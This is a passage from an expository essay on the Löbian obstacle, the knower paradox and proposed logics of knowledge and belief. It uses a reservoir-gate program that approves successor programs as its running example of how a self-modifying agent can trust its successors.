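A1 might try to approve A0 by checking each possible pair. A correct pair, such as 2 and 6, is no problem. For each wrong pair, such as 3 and 5, A1 must prove that A0 will not write it. A0 would write 3 and 5 only if it had a proof in T that 3 × 5 = 12. T also proves that 3 × 5 = 15, so T would have to be inconsistent. To rule this out, A1 must prove that T is consistent, which by Gödel's second theorem it can't do in T. So although A1 can recognise every wrong pair, it can't prove that A0 will avoid them.

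Giving A1 the missing step would make things worse. If T proved "if T proves that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12", then by Löb's theorem T would prove that 3 × 5 = 12. That proof would allow both agents to write 3 and 5, for a loss of 1000.

A1 could also run A0's program in advance and see that it writes 2 and 6. This would replace the soundness schema here, but it breaks the Vingean principle. If T is sound, A0 would never have written a wrong pair, so an A1 that cannot write to the registers itself gives up a payoff of 20 because it lacks a proof.

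### Successors with weaker theories

A1 can approve A0 if it reasons in a stronger theory than A0 does. Let T+1 be T plus axioms stating that T is sound. A1 has to cover every action at once, so it needs these axioms in a general form: for each formula A(x), "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)". If A1 reasons in T+1 and A0 reasons in T, A1 can take the missing step. In the register example, T+1 proves that T is consistent, and so that A0 will not write 3 and 5.

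Löb's theorem also applies to T+1, so A1 cannot approve a successor that reasons in T+1 or in a stronger theory. Everything provable in T+1 is provable in the stronger theory, so a proof that the stronger theory is sound would also show that T+1 is sound. A parent that approves A1 must itself reason in T+2, which is T+1 with axioms stating that T+1 is sound. In general, a parent that reasons in T+(n+1) can approve a successor that reasons in T+n.

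The engineers take no extra risk by starting with a theory stronger than T. If T is sound, the axioms added in T+1 are true, so T+1 is sound, and the same goes for T+2 and the rest. The engineers might therefore install a reservoir program that reasons in T+10 and offer it a better suggester every year. It can approve a replacement that reasons in T+9, which can approve one that reasons in T+8, and so on. After ten replacements the program reasons in T, and it cannot approve another with a theory as strong as its own.

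A parent could instead start with T+ω, which has the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on for every finite number. T+ω proves each of these theories sound, but by Löb's theorem it does not prove its own soundness. A parent that reasons in T+ω must therefore choose a particular T+n for its successor. It can set n to a million or a billion, but once it has chosen, the line can continue for only n more generations.

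We can form T+(ω+1) by adding axioms which state that T+ω is sound, then T+(ω+2), and so on. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes a similar sequence for the set theory ZFC, which adds statements of consistency rather than soundness and goes far past ω. The labels are ordinals, numbers that extend counting beyond the finite, and any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. From ω+2, for example, a line of agents can go to ω+1 and then to ω, but its next step is to some finite n. Starting higher lets the agents put off choosing n, and no fixed number limits how long the line can be, but every line still ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways round this with more elaborate theories, each of which has drawbacks.

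### What a weaker theory cannot prove

The successors also lose the ability to prove some theorems unrelated to trust. A well-known example concerns Goodstein sequences, named after the logician Reuben Goodstein. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written the same way in powers of 3, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it. The sequence continues with 5, 6 and so on.

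Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the first step gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the next gives 4 − 1 = 3. This 3 is smaller than the base, 4, so there is nothing left to replace, and the sequence goes down through 2 and 1 to 0. Starting from 4, which is 2^2, the first step gives 3^3 − 1 = 26, and the sequence continues with 41, 60 and 83. It eventually returns to 0, but only after more than 10^121,000,000 steps.

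Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, using infinite ordinals. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove this. For each particular starting number, PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0, and it also proves the statement "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". PA+1 can derive Goodstein's theorem from this statement using its general soundness axioms. So a parent that reasons in PA+1 can prove that a program computing these sequences halts for every starting number, but a successor that reasons in PA cannot.

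A better suggester does not make up for this, because it cannot find a proof that does not exist in PA. If an action were safe only because every Goodstein sequence ends, the parent could approve it but the successor could not. Few decisions about reservoir gates are likely to depend on such a theorem, so the first few steps down might make very little difference in practice. But the arrangement is still unsuited to self-improvement, since each generation is meant to be more capable than the last and instead can prove less.

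### Does an agent need to endorse its own rules?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the obstacle comes from a faulty definition of trust. In the post's account of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, trusting another agent means formally proving that its conclusions will be true. But every agent that acts on its reasoning already relies on that reasoning without such a proof. The reservoir program opens the gates when its checker passes a proof, and it doesn't need the sentence "whatever I prove is true" anywhere in its code. It can treat a valid proof from another agent the same way. The post adds that people do this all the time without Löb's theorem stopping them.

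A theory can follow a rule that resembles soundness without proving the soundness schema, □A → A. If PA is sound, then whenever it proves □A, it also proves A, as an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows. An agent that has proved "there is a proof that opening the gates is safe" may therefore conclude that opening them is safe.

When A1 considers building A0, however, it has proved only that □T(⌜b → G⌝) will hold if A0 takes action b. The rule applies only to what A1 has already proved, so A1 cannot use it for actions that A0 has yet to choose. A1 must instead state the rule as a premise, "if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal". An agent can follow the rule without endorsing this premise, but it needs the premise to choose a successor that will follow the same rule. Löb's theorem limits which sentences of this form T can prove.

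In the discussion under the post, a critic asks what happens if we write down the agent's unstated belief that its logic, L, is sound. An agent that reasons in L and holds this belief is in effect using a larger logic, L′. It can trust agents that use only L, but it cannot trust agents that share its belief in L's soundness, so it cannot trust itself. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* replies that the parent does not care what its successor believes about L, as long as the successor acts only on valid proofs in L.

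That reply works for only one generation. A successor that acts only on proofs in L cannot use the belief that L is sound, so it cannot approve a successor of its own that reasons in L. If it can use that belief, it acts on L′, and its parent cannot approve it. L′ is related to L as T+1 is to T, so the line of successors has the same length.

The engineers could still write an exception that lets the program install any replacement with the same checker and the same theory, without a proof that doing so is safe. If T is sound and the rest of the code is correct, no replacement will ever open the gates because of a false theorem. But the program would be relying on the engineers' judgment, and it could not work out for itself whether the exception should also cover a design they had not foreseen.

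## Should closure or factivity be given up?

Kaplan and Montague derived their contradiction from factivity, known factivity and closure. According to Jerzak, the orthodox view is that one of the three must be given up. The choice affects the reservoir program because it needs something like all three to approve a replacement. The replacement's conclusions must be true, and the program must know that they are and infer from this that the gates will be safe.

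### A counterexample to closure

Maitzen (1998) argues in *The Knower Paradox and Epistemic Closure* that the paradox refutes closure, even in its most widely accepted general forms. To see how it could, suppose factivity and known factivity are both correct. As before, D is equivalent to K(⌜¬D⌝), and F is the instance of factivity K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. Factivity makes D false. By known factivity the agent knows F, and F implies ¬D. But the agent cannot know ¬D, because then D would be true, so closure fails.

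People often overlook what follows from their knowledge, and careful versions of closure allow for this. *Cognition and Epistemic Closure* (Bogdan, 1985) discusses a version on which someone who knows P also knows Q if they realise that P implies Q and accept Q as a result. If the agent notices that F implies ¬D and accepts ¬D for that reason, then by this principle it knows ¬D, and the contradiction returns. Restricting closure to inferences from a single premise does not help either, because the paradox needs only the premise F. That restriction is meant for arguments in which small doubts about many premises add up.

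If closure is at fault, the agent does not know ¬D even though it accepts ¬D, ¬D is true, and the agent has validly inferred it from something it knows. Philosophers who reject closure on other grounds can explain why knowledge is missing in their own cases. Robert Nozick, whose view is covered in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles*, held that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. On this view, you know that you have hands, because you would notice if you lost them, but you don't know that you are not a handless brain in a vat, because a brain fed the right illusions would also believe that it wasn't one. This explanation does not apply to ¬D, because factivity guarantees that ¬D is true, so there is no case to consider in which knowledge is factive and ¬D is false.

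The paradox does not rule out all closure. Both F and ¬D contain K, so the derivation does not affect inferences between sentences without K, such as the step from "gates 3 and 4 are shut" to "gate 4 is shut". This limited closure is consistent with factivity and known factivity. Suppose the agent knows exactly the theorems of PA that do not contain K, together with every instance of factivity. The theorems are true. An instance K(⌜A⌝) → A could be false only if the agent knew A and A were false, but A is shorter than the instance, so induction on sentence length shows that everything the agent knows is true. The agent also knows every K-free consequence of its K-free knowledge. It does not know ¬D, so D is false and there is no contradiction.

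The reservoir program needs more than this. If its successor is the same kind of verifier, then the sentence "if the successor verifies that opening the gates is safe, opening them is safe" contains K. The program might know this sentence, and know that its successor acts only on what it has verified, but still not be entitled to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe. It then could not use what it knows to approve the successor.

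### The paradox without closure

Cross (2001), in *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure*, presents a version that does not depend on closure and uses it to rebut the argument against closure. The new version replaces K with a predicate K′, where K′(x) means that x follows from something the agent knows:

K′(x): for some y, K(y) and I(y, x).

The agent may never have thought of x. Cross's version needs the counterparts of factivity and known factivity for K′:

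K′(⌜A⌝) → A

K′(⌜K′(⌜A⌝) → A⌝)

Let D′ be equivalent to K′(⌜¬D′⌝), and let F′ be K′(⌜¬D′⌝) → ¬D′. As in the original paradox, F′ implies ¬D′, so D′ is false. By the counterpart of known factivity, F′ follows from something the agent knows. Joining the proof of F′ to the proof of ¬D′ from F′ gives a proof of ¬D′ from something the agent knows. So K′(⌜¬D′⌝) holds, and D′ is also true. Joining the proofs replaces the closure assumption, which Kaplan and Montague needed at this point to show that the agent knows the conclusion.

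Gabriel Uzquiano replied to Cross in 2004, and de Vos and colleagues describe their dispute as being about the status of an assumption in Cross's version. The factivity of K′ is hard to deny, since whatever follows from a truth is true. The counterpart of known factivity is easier to question. Each instance of known factivity concerns a single sentence A and has the form "if the agent knows A, then A", whereas F′ is the claim that if any sentence the agent knows implies ¬D′, then ¬D′. Even an agent that knows every separate instance of factivity does not obviously know anything that implies F′.

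An opponent of closure can therefore accept known factivity for K and reject it for K′. But this weakens the case against closure. An opponent who holds that nothing the agent knows guarantees the truth of the consequences of its knowledge has little reason to insist that the agent knows that what it knows is true. And without known factivity, closure and factivity are consistent. Both hold, for example, if the agent knows exactly the theorems of PA.

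Montague's own version is a more direct problem for giving up closure, because it needs only factivity and necessitation. An opponent of closure might reply that necessitation is a kind of closure too, since it makes the agent know everything that follows from the theory's axioms. That is a fair point about people, who do not know all the theorems of arithmetic. But the proof of Montague's sentence takes only five lines, and the opponent would have to say that an agent can check all five and still not know the conclusion.

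### Knowing that one's knowledge is true

Giving up factivity itself is less attractive. According to *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test* (2014), Paul Égré defines a knowledge predicate as one that satisfies factivity, so a predicate without it does not express knowledge on this definition. It expresses something like belief, for which Thomason found a similar problem. Such a predicate would also be of little use to the engineers, because a program could verify that its successor is safe when the successor is dangerous.

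Giving up known factivity is a smaller change. Everything the agent knows is still true, but the agent does not know every instance of the principle that what it knows is true. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* treats this change as one possible resolution of the paradox, and notes that it requires departing from the usual semantics for knowledge, in which an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world it cannot rule out. If factivity holds in all worlds, the agent therefore knows it.

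The obvious objection is that truth is part of what "knowledge" means, so anyone who understands the word knows that knowledge is factive. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* answers with Gödel's distinction between proof and knowledge that comes from outside mathematics. A mathematician may understand that whatever she knows is true and still reject K(⌜K(⌜A⌝) → A⌝), because she doubts that mathematics can prove K(⌜A⌝) → A. On this reply, K covers only the knowledge she can establish by proof.

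Known factivity need not be given up entirely. Aldini, Alexander and Graziani, in *Knowledge-of-own-factivity*, keep the part of it that concerns the past. They return to the surprise test and first widen the definition of surprise. Students are surprised if the test comes on a day when they did not know it would, but also if, for example, they knew it would be on Friday and it came on Wednesday. Factivity makes the second case impossible, but the students can rule it out only if they know that their own knowledge is factive.

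If the students know that all their knowledge, past and future, is true, the teacher's announcement still leads to a contradiction. Aldini and colleagues instead assume that on each day the students know only that their knowledge on earlier days was true. They prove that the announcement is then consistent for any week with at least three school days. For the class that meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the example in their proof is a week with a surprise test on Monday.

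Aldini and colleagues justify the restriction by pointing out that the students accept whatever the teacher tells them but cannot predict that the teacher will never say anything false. For the students, K stands for what they can deduce from the teacher's statements. An observer who knows that the teacher is truthful can call this knowledge, even if the students cannot. The teacher could try to reassure the students by announcing that their conclusions are always true. Aldini and colleagues reply that the announcements would then form a theory that proves its own consistency, and the contradiction would be an instance of Gödel's second theorem. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the same restriction would resolve a dated version of the knower paradox, with a sentence such as "we know tonight that this sentence is false".

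Under this restriction, the reservoir program can trust its earlier verifications but not its later ones. On Tuesday it can know that everything it verified on Monday is true, so a successor could rely on its parent's results. But the parent has to approve the successor on Monday, and to do that it would need to know that Tuesday's verifications will be true.

### Thin and thick knowledge

Whether known factivity is plausible depends on what it takes to know something. Dean and Kurokawa (2014) suggest in *The Paradox of the Knower revisited* that the debate about closure raises the same question. Knowledge may be a thin notion, separate from evidence and justification, or a thick one that resembles mathematical proof.

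The agent that knew the K-free theorems of PA and every instance of factivity had knowledge only in a thin sense, because we put true sentences on a list and called them known without requiring the agent to have any reason for believing them. We can add instances of factivity to such a list, but the list need not contain their consequences.

On the thick notion, knowing A means having a proof of A, or at least that a proof exists. Closure is then very plausible, because a proof of A can be extended to a proof of whatever follows from A. Known factivity would require a proof, for each A, that if A is provable then A is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can prove this only for the sentences it already proves. The thick notion therefore favours keeping closure and giving up known factivity, for a reason that does not depend on the paradox.

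Ordinary mathematical knowledge does not quite match provability in a fixed theory. De Vos and colleagues give the example of Catalan's conjecture, which says that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive powers (squares, cubes and so on) of positive whole numbers. Catalan stated it in 1844, and Mihăilescu proved it in 2002. They assume that it has a proof in PA, in which case it was already provable before 2002, though nobody knew it. Conversely, mathematicians can know that Gödel's unprovable sentence for PA is true by reasoning outside PA. The thick notion fits the reservoir program better, since the program accepts a sentence only when its checker has passed a proof.

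### Provability in place of knowledge

Égré argued in 2005 that three existing accounts of provability each offer a solution to the knower paradox. In one, Brian Skyrms built a sequence of languages in which a provability predicate applies to quoted sentences from lower languages, not to code numbers. The diagonal lemma therefore does not give a sentence equivalent to "my negation is provable", and the derivation stops at its first line. A verifier restricted to these languages could say that a particular sentence its successor has proved is true, but it could not use the arithmetic of code numbers to reason about the successor's proofs in general.

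A solution based on work by Robert Solovay keeps self-reference. Solovay studied two systems in which □A means that PA proves A. GL, which includes necessitation, describes what PA can prove about its own provability. GLS describes what is true about provability in PA. It contains all the theorems of GL and every instance of □A → A, but its only rule lets us infer B from A and A → B. Without necessitation, we cannot get from □A → A to □(□A → A). If we read □ as knowledge, factivity holds but known factivity does not, so the derivation stops at line 6, where the agent was supposed to know F.

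Under GLS, the engineers can conclude more than the program can. If they reason in PA plus the soundness schema for PA, they can infer that any given sentence the program proves in PA is true. The program knows only what PA proves, which does not include the schema, so it cannot draw the same conclusion about a successor that also uses PA. The engineers' theory is one step stronger than the program's, much as a parent's theory T+1 is one step stronger than its successor's theory T.

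### Levels of knowledge

C. Anthony Anderson proposed a solution in 1983 that extends this one step to infinitely many. It replaces K with a series of predicates K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. The agent knows a sentence at level 0 if Robinson arithmetic proves it. It knows a sentence at level 1 if Robinson arithmetic proves it with the help of factivity for K₀. Level 2 adds factivity for K₁, and the series continues in the same way. Factivity and closure hold at every level, but the agent knows that a level is factive only from the next level up:

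K₁(⌜K₀(⌜A⌝) → A⌝), but not K₀(⌜K₀(⌜A⌝) → A⌝).

Let D be equivalent to K₀(⌜¬D⌝), "the agent knows at level 0 that D is false". Factivity for K₀ again implies ¬D. The agent knows this instance of factivity at level 1, so by closure it knows ¬D at level 1. Deriving D would require the agent to know ¬D at level 0, and it does not.

Anderson's levels are more permissive than the hierarchy that Grim criticised as ad hoc, since K₀ can apply to sentences that contain K₀. Anderson argues that a sentence the agent cannot know at one level may still have a proof, and that the agent comes to know the sentence at the next level by understanding that proof. Poggiolesi argues in *Three solutions to the knower paradox* that the solution rests on an incorrect argument. According to de Vos and colleagues, the objection is that Anderson switches between two notions of proof. They do not think this is a serious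 fault, because people acquire knowledge in different ways, but they point out that two kinds of proof support two levels of knowledge, not infinitely many.

Dividing knowledge into levels has some support from outside this debate. Paseau (2008), in *Fitch's Argument and Typing Knowledge*, defends the idea in response to Frederic Fitch's argument that if all truths are knowable, then all truths are known. Paseau compares the reasons for dividing knowledge into levels with the reasons for dividing truth that way.

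A verifier at level 1 can know that a successor at level 0 is reliable, but it cannot know at level 1 that another level 1 verifier is. A line of successors therefore descends through the levels and ends at level 0, like the line of ever weaker theories.

### How the solutions compare

De Vos and colleagues assess the three solutions by the philosopher Susan Haack's 1978 criteria. A solution to a paradox should include a consistent theory that shows which premise or rule to reject. It should also give a reason to reject that premise or rule, other than that it leads to the paradox. It should not be so narrow that closely related paradoxes remain, or so broad that it prevents reasoning we want to keep. The table gives their verdicts, some of which they call provisional because new arguments might change them.

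| Criterion | Skyrms | Anderson | Solovay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent reason | No, provisionally | Yes, provisionally | Yes, provisionally |
| Not too narrow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not too broad | No | Yes, provisionally | Yes, provisionally |

Skyrms's solution is too broad because it also excludes harmless self-reference, such as a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Anderson's does best at first, because Égré's only reason for using Solovay's logic GLS was that it avoids the paradox. De Vos and colleagues give two more reasons. If knowledge is provability, Löb's theorem already counts against known factivity. And GLS proves □A only when PA proves A, so adding factivity gives the agent no new knowledge. These reasons make Solovay's solution as well supported as Anderson's, and de Vos and colleagues prefer it because it needs only one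 kind of knowledge.

That preference depends on reading knowledge as provability, which suits a proof-based agent but is more doubtful for people. Their test for narrowness is also lenient, since they count any consistent solution as not too narrow. They do not assess the proposal to give up closure. By Haack's criteria, that proposal is independently motivated, for example by Nozick's work, but it is too narrow because Montague's version of the paradox remains.

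### Stating factivity with a truth predicate

Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, objects that levels are hard to motivate and hinder useful self-reference, such as in the definition of common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of A when everyone knows A, everyone knows that everyone knows A, and so on. A natural fixed-point definition says that A is common knowledge when everyone knows A and everyone knows that A is common knowledge.

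Gorbow's theory KT ("knowledge and truth") has a single knowledge predicate without levels and a truth predicate Tr. The table shows its main principles as Gorbow states them, simplified to one agent. DCB ("deductively closed belief") is a weaker theory contained in KT, with the closure and reflection axioms in the table but no axioms about truth.

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
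| Veracity | For every A, K(⌜A⌝) → Tr(⌜A⌝) | Everything the agent knows is true. |
| Closure | For all A and B, K(⌜A⌝) ∧ K(⌜A → B⌝) → K(⌜B⌝) | The agent knows what follows by a conditional it knows. |
| Reflection | For every A, □DCB(⌜A⌝) → K(⌜A⌝) | The agent knows every theorem of DCB. |
| Necessitation | From ⊢ A, infer ⊢ K(⌜A⌝) | The agent knows each theorem of KT. |
| Truth rules | From ⊢ A, infer ⊢ Tr(⌜A⌝), and the reverse | KT proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the sentence is true. |

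KT also has axioms that connect the truth of a complex sentence with the truth of its parts. For example, ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.

Factivity in the knower paradox has the form K(⌜A⌝) → A, whereas veracity gives only K(⌜A⌝) → Tr(⌜A⌝). The difference matters in Montague's derivation, where D is equivalent to ¬K(⌜D⌝) and the second line is K(⌜D⌝) → D. In KT we can suppose K(⌜D⌝) and infer Tr(⌜D⌝), but to infer D we would also need Tr(⌜D⌝) → D, which is one direction of the truth schema. KT does not prove this direction for every sentence, and it cannot prove it for D. The truth rules do not let us infer D either, because they apply only to theorems, not to suppositions. Kaplan and Montague's derivation fails at its second line for the same reason.

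KT proves Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, and therefore K(⌜A⌝) → A, for every sentence A that contains neither K nor Tr. For example, if the agent knows that gate 3 is shut, then gate 3 is shut. KT also proves veracity, the single general statement that everything the agent knows is true, and proves that the agent knows it. This looks like the self-endorsement that the paradox seemed to forbid.

Gorbow uses a procedure called revision to show that KT is consistent. We start with a guess about which sentences are true and use it to decide what the agent knows. We then work out which sentences come out true, replace the guess with the result, and repeat. Montague's sentence never settles on a truth value. In the simplest case, where the agent knows exactly the sentences we currently count as true, it alternates between true and false. But any finite set of KT's principles holds at every stage after enough revisions.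 Since a proof uses only finitely many principles, no proof in KT can end in a contradiction.

This solution inherits a defect from the theory of truth inside KT. For a certain property, that theory proves that each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on has it, one number at a time, but also proves that some number lacks it. Its claims about truth therefore cannot all be correct if those are the only numbers. Gorbow replies that every finite part of the theory is correct about the ordinary numbers for a suitable choice of which sentences count as true. KT's purely arithmetical theorems are therefore true, so the defect should not mislead an agent about what a program will compute. It is more troubling if the agent is supposed to reason about truth in general.

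In KT, the reservoir program can prove that, for every action b, if its successor knows that b is safe, then b is safe. But the successor acts when its checker passes a proof, so the program must also show that the successor knows any sentence with such a proof. If the successor's proofs are in DCB, the reflection axiom provides this step, and the program can approve the successor. If they are in KT, the step is unavailable, because it would let KT prove its own consistency. The program then has to assume, without proof, that its successor's proofs amount to knowledge.

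## Is it enough to limit what the agent knows about itself?

Löb's proof uses KK introspection at line 6. An agent that does not always know what it knows might therefore escape Löb's theorem while keeping factivity, closure and self-referential sentences, an idea Ahrenbach develops. The logicians Timothy Carlson and Samuel Alexander limit what an agent knows about its own program or reliability.

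### Dropping KK introspection

Ahrenbach begins with the standard logics. S4 is a logic of knowledge with factivity, closure, KK introspection and necessitation. S5 adds negative introspection, which means that if an agent does not know A, it knows that it does not know A. KD45 is a logic of belief that has both kinds of introspection but replaces factivity with consistency, which means that the agent never believes both A and ¬A.

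S4, S5 and KD45 all become inconsistent when we add fixed-point sentences. S4 meets the conditions for Löb's theorem, so if the agent knows KA → A, it knows A. KA → A is an axiom, so by necessitation the agent knows it for every A. The agent therefore knows every sentence, and by factivity every sentence is true, including contradictions. The same happens in S5, where KK introspection follows from factivity and negative introspection. In KD45, the agent's belief in its own consistency leads it to believe a contradiction, which the D axiom rules out.

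The usual defence of these logics is that they contain no self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people often add common knowledge, which is itself defined by a fixed point. Ahrenbach gives up KK introspection rather than factivity or consistency. Giving up factivity would need its own philosophical defence, and without consistency the logic would describe confused believers instead of setting a standard for reasoning. The table shows the main principles of the resulting logic, in which K and B are operators.

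| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure, and the same for B | K(A → C) → (KA → KC) | The agent knows what follows by a conditional it knows. |
| Factivity | KA → A | Whatever the agent knows is true. |
| Consistent belief | BA → ¬B¬A | The agent never believes both A and ¬A. |
| Knowledge entails belief | KA → BA | The agent believes whatever it knows. |
| Reasonable belief | BA → ¬B¬KA | The agent believes A only if it seems possible that it knows A. |
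| Necessitation | From ⊢ A, infer ⊢ KA | The agent knows every theorem. |

Under the new axiom, reasonable belief, a program that believes gate 3 is shut must not also believe that it does not know this. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger axiom BA → BKA, under which an agent that believes A also believes that it knows A. Since knowledge entails belief, the agent would then believe that it believes A, which would bring back KK introspection for belief. A second, weaker logic requires only that an agent that believes A does not *know* that it does not know A.

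To show that Löb's theorem fails for belief, Ahrenbach gives a model with two possible worlds, w and v. At each world, the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible there. At both w and v, it considers only v possible, and p is false at v, so it does not believe p at either world. Since Bp is false at v, Bp → p is true there, and the agent therefore believes Bp → p at w. This makes Löb's theorem for belief, B(Bp → p) → Bp, false at w.

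But this model cannot contain a sentence L equivalent to BL → p, which Löb's proof needs. At v the agent believes exactly what is true at v, so BL has the same truth value as L. Since p is false there, L would be equivalent to its own negation. The axioms of KD45 also hold in the model, although Ahrenbach argues that KD45 fails. The model therefore shows only that Löb's theorem does not follow when the language has no fixed-point sentences.

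### The contradictions that remain

Ahrenbach does not test the new logic against Montague's derivation, which needs only factivity and necessitation. The logic keeps both for K. Applying the derivation to the axioms in the table takes four lines and uses a sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent does not know D".

| Line | Sentence | Principle used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D ↔ ¬KD | Fixed-point sentence |
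| 2 | KD → D | Factivity |
| 3 | D | Logic, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | KD | Necessitation, from 3 |

Line 3 holds because if D were false, the agent would know D by line 1, and D would then be true by line 2. Lines 1 and 3 give ¬KD, which contradicts line 4. The same four lines work in S4 and S5, so KK introspection was not their only problem. Aldini and colleagues similarly derive the surprise test's contradiction without KK introspection, and they note that a dated version of the principle is compatible with their solution.

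Forbidding fixed points for K and allowing them only for B would conflict with Ahrenbach's own argument, since common knowledge is a fixed point for K. It would also leave the new logic inconsistent. Let G be equivalent to ¬BG, "the agent does not believe this sentence". If the agent knew G, then G would be true and the agent would not believe it, but knowledge entails belief. So the agent does not know G. Since we have proved ¬KG, by necessitation the agent knows ¬KG, and therefore believes it. By reasonable belief, the agent then does not believe G, so G is true. This proves G, so necessitation gives KG, which contradicts ¬KG. Ahrenbach's weaker logic fails in the same way, because the agent also *knows* that it does not know G.

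A more selective ban would allow only fixed points like the one for common knowledge, in which the sentence does not refer to itself under a negation or in the "if" part of a conditional. This excludes D and G, but also the sentence in Löb's proof. S4, S5 and KD45 would then be safe unchanged, and there would be no reason to drop KK introspection. But an agent that applies K or B to code numbers cannot adopt the ban, because the diagonal lemma also supplies the forbidden sentences.

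### Belief without knowledge

Removing K from Ahrenbach's logic leaves closure, consistency and necessitation for belief. These three principles are compatible with self-reference, because they follow from a consistent theory of truth if we read "true" as "believed". Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published this theory in 1987, and its axioms and rules for truth also appear in Gorbow's KT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, the theory's arithmetical theorems are all correct. It therefore does not prove 0 = 0′, so it is consistent, and so are the weaker principles for belief.

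Vann McGee discovered a further limit in 1985. Suppose we add the principle that an agent which believes A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on also believes "A(x) for every x". Let B\*A mean that the agent believes A, believes that it believes A, and so on for every finite number of steps. Let M be equivalent to ¬B\*M. If B\*M held, the agent would believe M and therefore ¬B\*M. It would also believe BM, BBM and so on, and by the added principle it would believe B\*M. A consistent agent can't believe both B\*M and ¬B\*M, so we have proved ¬B\*M, and therefore M.

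Necessitation now gives BM, BBM, BBBM and so on, one at a time. The theory thus proves every step in the series, but also proves that at least one step fails. Logicians call this defect ω-inconsistency, and the theory of truth inside KT has it too. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (Stern 2017) shows that the result follows from Löb's theorem. If we may infer a general statement once we have proved all its instances, B\* satisfies KK introspection and the other conditions for Löb's theorem, even if B does not satisfy KK introspection.

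An agent can avoid McGee's result by rejecting the added principle. An agent that believes only what PA proves already rejects it, as the example of Goodstein sequences shows.

Whether or not it accepts that principle, such an agent can believe that its beliefs are consistent, but it cannot believe, for every A, that if it believes A then A is true. If it did, applying this belief to G would lead it to believe G, and hence ¬BG. We would then have proved BG, so by necessitation it would also believe BG, and its beliefs would be inconsistent.

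Belief in consistency would still be useful in the register example, where the parent had to show that its successor would not write 3 and 5. If the successor wrote only numbers it believed to be right, the parent could argue that the successor believes 3 × 5 = 15 and so does not believe 3 × 5 = 12. But the successor acts on proofs, so the parent would also have to show that the successor believes everything its theory proves. If both use the same theory, that theory would then prove its own consistency. The connection between belief and the program that produces it therefore matters as much as the principles for belief.

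### A machine that knows it is some machine

Reinhardt's theorem says that no machine can know both that its knowledge is factive and which program it is. Reinhardt also conjectured that a machine can know its own factivity together with the weaker fact that it is *some* program. If W(e) is the set of numbers that program e lists, the two claims about the program are, for each formula A(x):

for some e, K(for every x, KA(x) ↔ x ∈ W(e)),

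K(for some e and every x, KA(x) ↔ x ∈ W(e)).

The first means that the machine knows which program lists the numbers it knows to have a given property. The second means that it knows such a program exists, without necessarily knowing which one it is. Reinhardt's argument uses a sentence about the list produced by one particular program. With only the second kind of knowledge, the machine can form such a sentence for every program, but it doesn't know which sentence is about itself.

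Known factivity is fairly easy to arrange on its own. Let Σ be a theory that contains arithmetic, closure and factivity, and let the machine list everything Σ proves. To show that everything on the list is true, *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* first interprets KA as "Σ proves A and A is true". Factivity then holds by definition, and we can check the other axioms one by one, so every theorem of Σ is true. The condition "A is true" therefore makes no difference, and the machine knows exactly the theorems of Σ, including factivity.

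This method does not extend easily to a theory that also contains "I am some program". That sentence is true only if some program can list what the machine knows. To establish that such a program exists, the method first has to show that all the theorems are true, and "I am some program" is now one of them.

Carlson avoided this circularity in 2000 and proved Reinhardt's conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. The first step of the proof, stratification, splits K into levels labelled with ordinals, so that a claim about knowledge at one level depends only on lower levels. The second step, collapsing, shows that suitably chosen levels are similar enough that we can erase the labels. Anderson's solution to the knower paradox also used levels, but Carlson's appear only in the proof, and the finished machine has a single K. The proof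 relies on advanced results about ordinals, but Alexander (2013) proves a weaker version of the conjecture by elementary methods in *Fast-collapsing theories*.

Carlson's machine is consistent only because K is an operator. If K were a predicate, the machine's principles of factivity, known factivity and closure would lead to Kaplan and Montague's contradiction. Adding a truth predicate could also lead to a contradiction, depending on the principles for truth. Saul Kripke pointed out in 1975, in a passage quoted in *Modality and Axiomatic Theories of Truth I*, that a necessity operator and a truth predicate together define a necessity predicate. In the same way, "the agent knows that x is true" has a free variable, so the diagonal lemma applies to it.

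### A machine that knows its own code

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, makes the opposite choice and builds a machine that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know its own factivity. For each number n, let Σ(n) be a theory with arithmetic, closure, KK introspection and the statement, for each sentence A, that the machine knows A if and only if program n lists A. For any given n, a program can list the theorems of Σ(n). Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets us write programs that use their own code, then gives an n for which program n lists the theorems of Σ(n), and the machine knows exactly these theorems.

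The statement about program n is then true because of how we chose n, and the other axioms are also true, so everything the machine knows is true. But factivity is not among the axioms of Σ(n), and we cannot add it. K is again an operator, but the machine knows that KA is equivalent to "program n lists A", which is a statement about a code number. The diagonal lemma applies to that statement. Löb's theorem therefore applies to the machine's knowledge, so the machine knows KA → A only for sentences A that it already knows.

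Both machines keep KK introspection. Carlson's gives up knowledge of which program it is, and Alexander's gives up known factivity.

### A successor with the same code

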